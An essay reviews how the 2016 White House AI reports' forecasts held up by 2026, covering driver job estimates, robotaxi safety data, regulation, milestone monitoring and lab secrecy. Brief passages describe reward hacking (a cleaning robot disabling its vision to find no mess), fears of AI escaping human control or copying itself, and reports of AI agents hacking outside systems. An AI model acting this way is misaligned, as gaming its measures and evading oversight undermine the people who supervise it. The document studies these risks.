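The December report's most detailed job estimate concerned automated vehicles. The CEA picked occupations that consist largely of driving and gave each a range of weights, based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. A weight of 0.60 meant about 60 percent of the jobs in that occupation were under threat.

For heavy trucks, the low estimate is 1,678,280 × 0.80, or about 1,342,620 jobs, and the high estimate is 1,678,280 × 1.0, or every job in the occupation. The Executive Office of the President gave these figures for all six groups:

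| Drivers | Jobs in 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light trucks and delivery | 826,510 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client buses | 505,560 | 0.30–0.40 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-sharing | 364,000 | 0.90–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 180,960 | 0.60–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
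| Transit and intercity buses | 168,620 | 0.60–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

The low estimates add up to 400 more than the published total because the CEA rounded the ride-sharing figure.

Heavy-truck driving accounts for more than half of the total at both ends of the range. The ride-sharing row is the least reliable, because the CEA extrapolated the number of Uber drivers from the company's earlier growth. The CEA left out people who drive only as a small part of their work, such as salespeople, because a self-driving car would probably make them more productive. It also made no allowance for new jobs.

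There were more truck drivers in 2025 than in 2015. The 2015 figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*, and the 2025 figures are from a copy of the bureau's data in officeblues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*.

| Heavy truck drivers | May 2015 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,678,280 | 2,062,040 | +23% |
| Mean hourly pay | $20.43 | $28.71 | +41% |

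The two counts do not cover quite the same people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* uses a newer definition that explicitly includes tow-truck drivers, but they are very unlikely to account for an increase of almost 384,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so real pay went up slightly. The newer job codes also regroup bus, taxi and shuttle drivers, which makes their old and new counts hard to compare. The bureau's survey excludes self-employed ride-sharing drivers.

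### Driverless taxis and trucks

When the bureau made its May 2025 count, there were too few driverless vehicles to noticeably affect these totals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,500 cars, and roughly 2,500 by that November. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, had just begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. If each of Waymo's 1,500 cars did the work of three full-time drivers, the fleet replaced about 4,500 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the CEA's low estimate. These fleet figures are too old to measure how far automation had gone by December 2026, but under the same assumption, a fleet of 15,000 cars would replace about 45,000 jobs, or 2 percent of the low estimate.

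The National Science and Technology Council also predicted that automated vehicles would "in the long run" probably save many lives, partly by reducing driver error. Early crash comparisons are encouraging. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same cities.

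Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and its cars covered those miles on city streets in a few places, mostly with mild weather. The comparison could not establish whether the cars save lives, because it covered fewer than the roughly 80 million miles that Americans drive for each road death. The evidence clearly favours the forecast for robotaxis, but the comparison does not apply to heavy trucks, which drive mostly on highways and make up most of the CEA's estimate.

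### What can still be tested

The CEA's wording makes the driver estimate very hard to refute. It covered jobs that automation might threaten "or substantially alter", and the CEA warned that the changes could take "years or decades". The forecast might therefore count as correct if drivers keep their jobs but use new software, and it would not be refuted if their work were still unchanged in 2040. The estimate appeared in a part of the report on the near term, so many readers probably took it as a warning of early job losses. In that sense, it was wrong for truck drivers, at least up to May 2025.

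The CEA's weights are easier to test because they predict that long-haul truckers and ride-sharing drivers will lose the largest share of jobs once automated vehicles are common. School-bus drivers should lose a much smaller share because someone still has to look after the children. Delivery drivers should also have some protection because they often have to load and unload parcels. If school-bus jobs disappeared as fast as trucking jobs, the CEA would have been wrong about the protection that other tasks give, regardless of when it happened. A first test could compare the earnings and hours of ride-sharing drivers in cities where robotaxis have run for several years with those in similar cities without them.

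The CEA found that truck and delivery drivers earned more than other workers with the same education, and feared that displaced drivers would not regain that premium. So far there is no sign of a glut of truckers. Their median pay rose by 29.6 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to Wagedex.

The CEA made a clearer prediction when it compared drivers with housecleaners. Both jobs need relatively little schooling, and a self-driving car and a cleaning robot must both navigate complicated spaces. But a car has a definite destination and a set of rules, while "clean the house" is a much vaguer instruction. The CEA therefore expected automation to affect drivers more in the near to medium term. It was right about the technology, since robotaxis carry paying passengers and no robot can do the full range of housework.

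The effect on jobs is harder to compare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 860,670 maids and housekeeping cleaners in May 2025, but its survey excludes private households and the self-employed, so it misses many people who clean homes.

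## Advice on regulating and monitoring AI

Because the NSTC thought general AI was decades away, it advised the government to focus on the risks of narrow AI. It recommended that agencies adapt their existing rules and that officials watch for signs of more powerful AI.

### Superintelligence and current policy

In the October report, the NSTC considered the fear that machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on the longer-term ones.

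This argument holds even if superintelligence is likely. If the same policies are best either way, an official who puts the danger at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should do the same things. The argument fails if some policy makes sense only to people who take the danger seriously. By late 2026, politicians and companies had proposed at least two such policies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Some people might support a pause to protect jobs, but a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if somebody might build it. Congress has not passed the bill.

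Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing and lets the government block risky training. Much of this would also help against cyberattacks or faulty products. But he also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The main reason for such a delay would be to slow a runaway process of AI improving AI, which the NSTC had thought "far from certain" to be possible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

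The measures already in effect are weaker evidence against the NSTC. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, so fears about losing control did influence the law. But it also mentions chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, which alone could have justified most of these powers.

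The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 hardly counts against the NSTC, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Two weeks before signing the accord, Trump had complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He dismissed the warnings but still wanted auditors and safety teams, which is roughly what one would expect from the NSTC's argument.

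Defenders of the NSTC can also point out that its claim covered only the near to medium term, which may well be shorter than ten years. In 2016 even people who were very worried about superintelligence mostly asked for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about the danger for years, called the October report "very promising" and singled out its support for long-term safety research. In public comments excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for work on four technical problems, and Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to learn to search for ways their systems might fail, as computer security specialists do.

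The NSTC quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Amodei, and noted that he had spoken at its workshop on safety. The paper describes a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess to clean. Switching off its vision is an example of **reward hacking**, in which a system scores well by its designers' measure without doing what they wanted. Another problem in the paper is how to supervise a robot whose work people can check only occasionally.

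Bostrom's institute recommended research on reward hacking and supervision to address long-term dangers. Alex Kozak of X, a technology laboratory formerly part of Google, endorsed the paper's list as a guide to making safer products. The NSTC was therefore right about research policy: the same work made sense whether or not the long-term fears were justified.

The argument is much less convincing for laws that slow or stop development. The NSTC also did not define "near-to-medium term" or name an event after which officials should reconsider, so a reader in 2026 could still cite the sentence as a reason to wait.

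### Adapting existing regulations

The NSTC's own advice on regulation was mostly about where to start. If existing rules covered a risk, it advised officials to check first whether those rules already dealt with it or needed adapting. If new requirements threatened to raise costs or delay useful products, it advised them to look for ways to reduce that burden without reducing safety.

The NSTC reported a stronger view, that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time", as the general consensus of those who answered its request for public comments. It did not explicitly endorse this view, but its recommendations are consistent with it. A year later, its subcommittee's co-chair summarised the advice in a set of slides as "adaptive and incremental" regulation (Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*).

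The commenters chose to write in, so a consensus among them is weak evidence of what experts or the public think. They included Boeing, OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce, whose representative dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that private developers were already ahead on the serious questions, and cited OpenAI, then a non-profit that described itself as free of any need to make money. That example is much less reassuring now that OpenAI sells some of the world's most widely used AI products.

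The NSTC chose automated vehicles as its main example of how existing regulators could adapt, so they are a fair test of its advice. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation had published a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states that separated federal from state responsibilities. It also reviewed the powers that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, already had and others it might seek. The assessment was guidance that companies could ignore. The department updated the policy regularly, as planned. The *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), from the White House science office (OSTP), lists a later version, AV 3.0, among that year's achievements.

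The NSTC also found that carmakers, unlike airlines, had no industry-wide way to share data on accidents and other incidents. Only fatal road accidents were reported consistently, and states and cities collected data on the rest in different ways, if at all. Without records of lesser crashes and near misses, a company would have to drive its cars many more miles to show that they were safe. The NSTC recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry to share more data.

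NHTSA filled part of this gap in June 2021, nearly five years later, with an order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. It used powers it already had, as the NSTC had expected regulators to do. NHTSA enforced the order against the robotaxi company Cruise, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million after its reports on a San Francisco crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But the order does not require companies to report near misses, and the crash counts are hard to compare because they don't include the number of miles driven. NHTSA also relaxed some of the requirements in 2025.

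Congress has been slower than the regulator. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let manufacturers sell many more vehicles that did not meet safety standards written for human drivers. The Senate did not pass it, and by the end of 2025 there was no comprehensive federal law on automated vehicles. States decided whether driverless cars could use their roads, while NHTSA granted exemptions and began planning changes to standards that assume a driver. Robotaxis began carrying paying passengers under this arrangement, so the NSTC was right that an existing regulator could cope without a broad new law. But the process was slow, and companies operating in several states had to follow different rules in each.

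Cars were also an easy case because one agency already set their safety standards and could recall them. No single agency has that role for a language model that writes software, answers medical questions and shops online. The NSTC's advice concerned "AI-enabled products", which made sense when each system had one use, but it gave officials little guidance on a system with thousands of uses. The EU addressed this by writing rules for general-purpose models themselves.

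Obama had moved in a similar direction by 2023. When President Joe Biden prepared an executive order on AI that October, Obama met industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination, an aide told ABC News (Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*). Obama recalled the 2016 report as a framework for adapting to new technology and urged Congress to follow Biden's lead, in a statement republished in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order*. The commenters' view applied only to 2016, so this does not contradict it.

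### Who would track the milestones

Putting off decisions about superintelligence was sensible only if someone would notice when to reconsider. Obama made this point in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence" in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out".

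The October report turned this into three recommendations. The subcommittee on machine learning and AI should follow progress, report regularly to senior officials, update its list of milestones and consider informing the public (Recommendation 10). The government should monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11). Companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they were likely to reach soon (Recommendation 12).

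The subcommittee's charter ran only from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to Garris. By the time of his slides, a State Department official had replaced Felten as co-chair. In June 2018 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, described the subcommittee as "recently reconstituted", which suggests that it had lapsed or become inactive. If so, the gap came at a bad time for monitoring AI. In June 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a year later OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model.

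The new subcommittee instead became the implementation arm of a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Trump administration created in May 2018. Its leaders came from the White House science office, the National Science Foundation and other research agencies, according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). The National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* gives the parent committee five functions, such as coordinating research and improving access to government data, but none is to track AI's progress. At its second meeting, the committee discussed tracking how well agencies were carrying out the government's research plan.

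The committee continued under Biden with much the same focus on research, according to the White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Biden came closer to Recommendation 12 with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which legally required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about that training and share their safety test results. The NSTC had only asked companies to cooperate. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

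Some monitoring survived. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the kind of work Recommendation 11 called for. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced AI systems. The framework is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to publish it.

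The government now has some of the information the NSTC wanted it to have, but getting it took years, and most of the arrangements depend on companies' goodwill. Universities and non-profit groups have done much of the public tracking. Stanford publishes an annual index of AI progress, and AI Impacts has repeated its survey of researchers, as the NSTC had hoped somebody would. These groups can count publications and test released models, but they cannot see what companies have built and not released.

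### Secrecy in the laboratories

In 2016 the NSTC said that commercial laboratories regularly announced and published their findings. It warned that competition might make them more secretive, which could hamper monitoring and worry the public.

Laboratories had become more secretive by March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. The NSTC had foreseen only competition as a reason for secrecy. Safety is harder to argue with, because a laboratory that thinks its methods are dangerous has good reason to hide them, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

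In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it examined internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

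METR was able to measure progress despite the secrecy, but readers cannot check the measurement and have to trust METR's judgement on a question that bears directly on how soon general AI might arrive. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so anyone relying on that report would have underestimated it too. Still, no laboratory published anything like a risk report in 2016, and the best-informed outsiders may now know more about safety inside some companies than anyone did then.

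Ten years after the NSTC quoted his research on how to supervise AI systems, Amodei runs a company that decides how much the public can learn about its own systems. His legislative plan would place outside evaluators inside laboratories, making access like METR's a legal requirement.

Public concern did increase, though people were apparently reacting mainly to what they had found out, not to secrecy. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) attributed the fears of that September to AI agents that had hacked outside systems and to safety researchers who had quit their companies.

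### Obama's warnings in September 2026

Obama spoke about AI again on 10 September 2026, at a private fundraising event with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Jeffries to prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI if Democrats won the House, and wanted 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue. Reuters took the remarks from a *New York Times* article based on a partial transcript from Obama's office.

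According to Fortune, he also wanted Democrats to have a plan for safety and for protecting children, and to work out where jobs would be lost and how to respond. In 2016 he had expected his children's or grandchildren's generation to deal with general AI. He was now asking for plans within one election cycle, although his remarks covered AI's effects broadly rather than superintelligence.

In an undated conversation with young leaders, Obama expressed worry about private control of AI. Governments had typically helped start earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, but AI was very expensive to develop and private companies controlled it. He wanted a "public regulatory structure" to steer AI towards broader benefits, and said he had "not yet seen" an effective one (Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*). The National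 Science and Technology Council had correctly predicted in 2016 that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI", but treated this mainly as a reason for the government to spend more on basic research.
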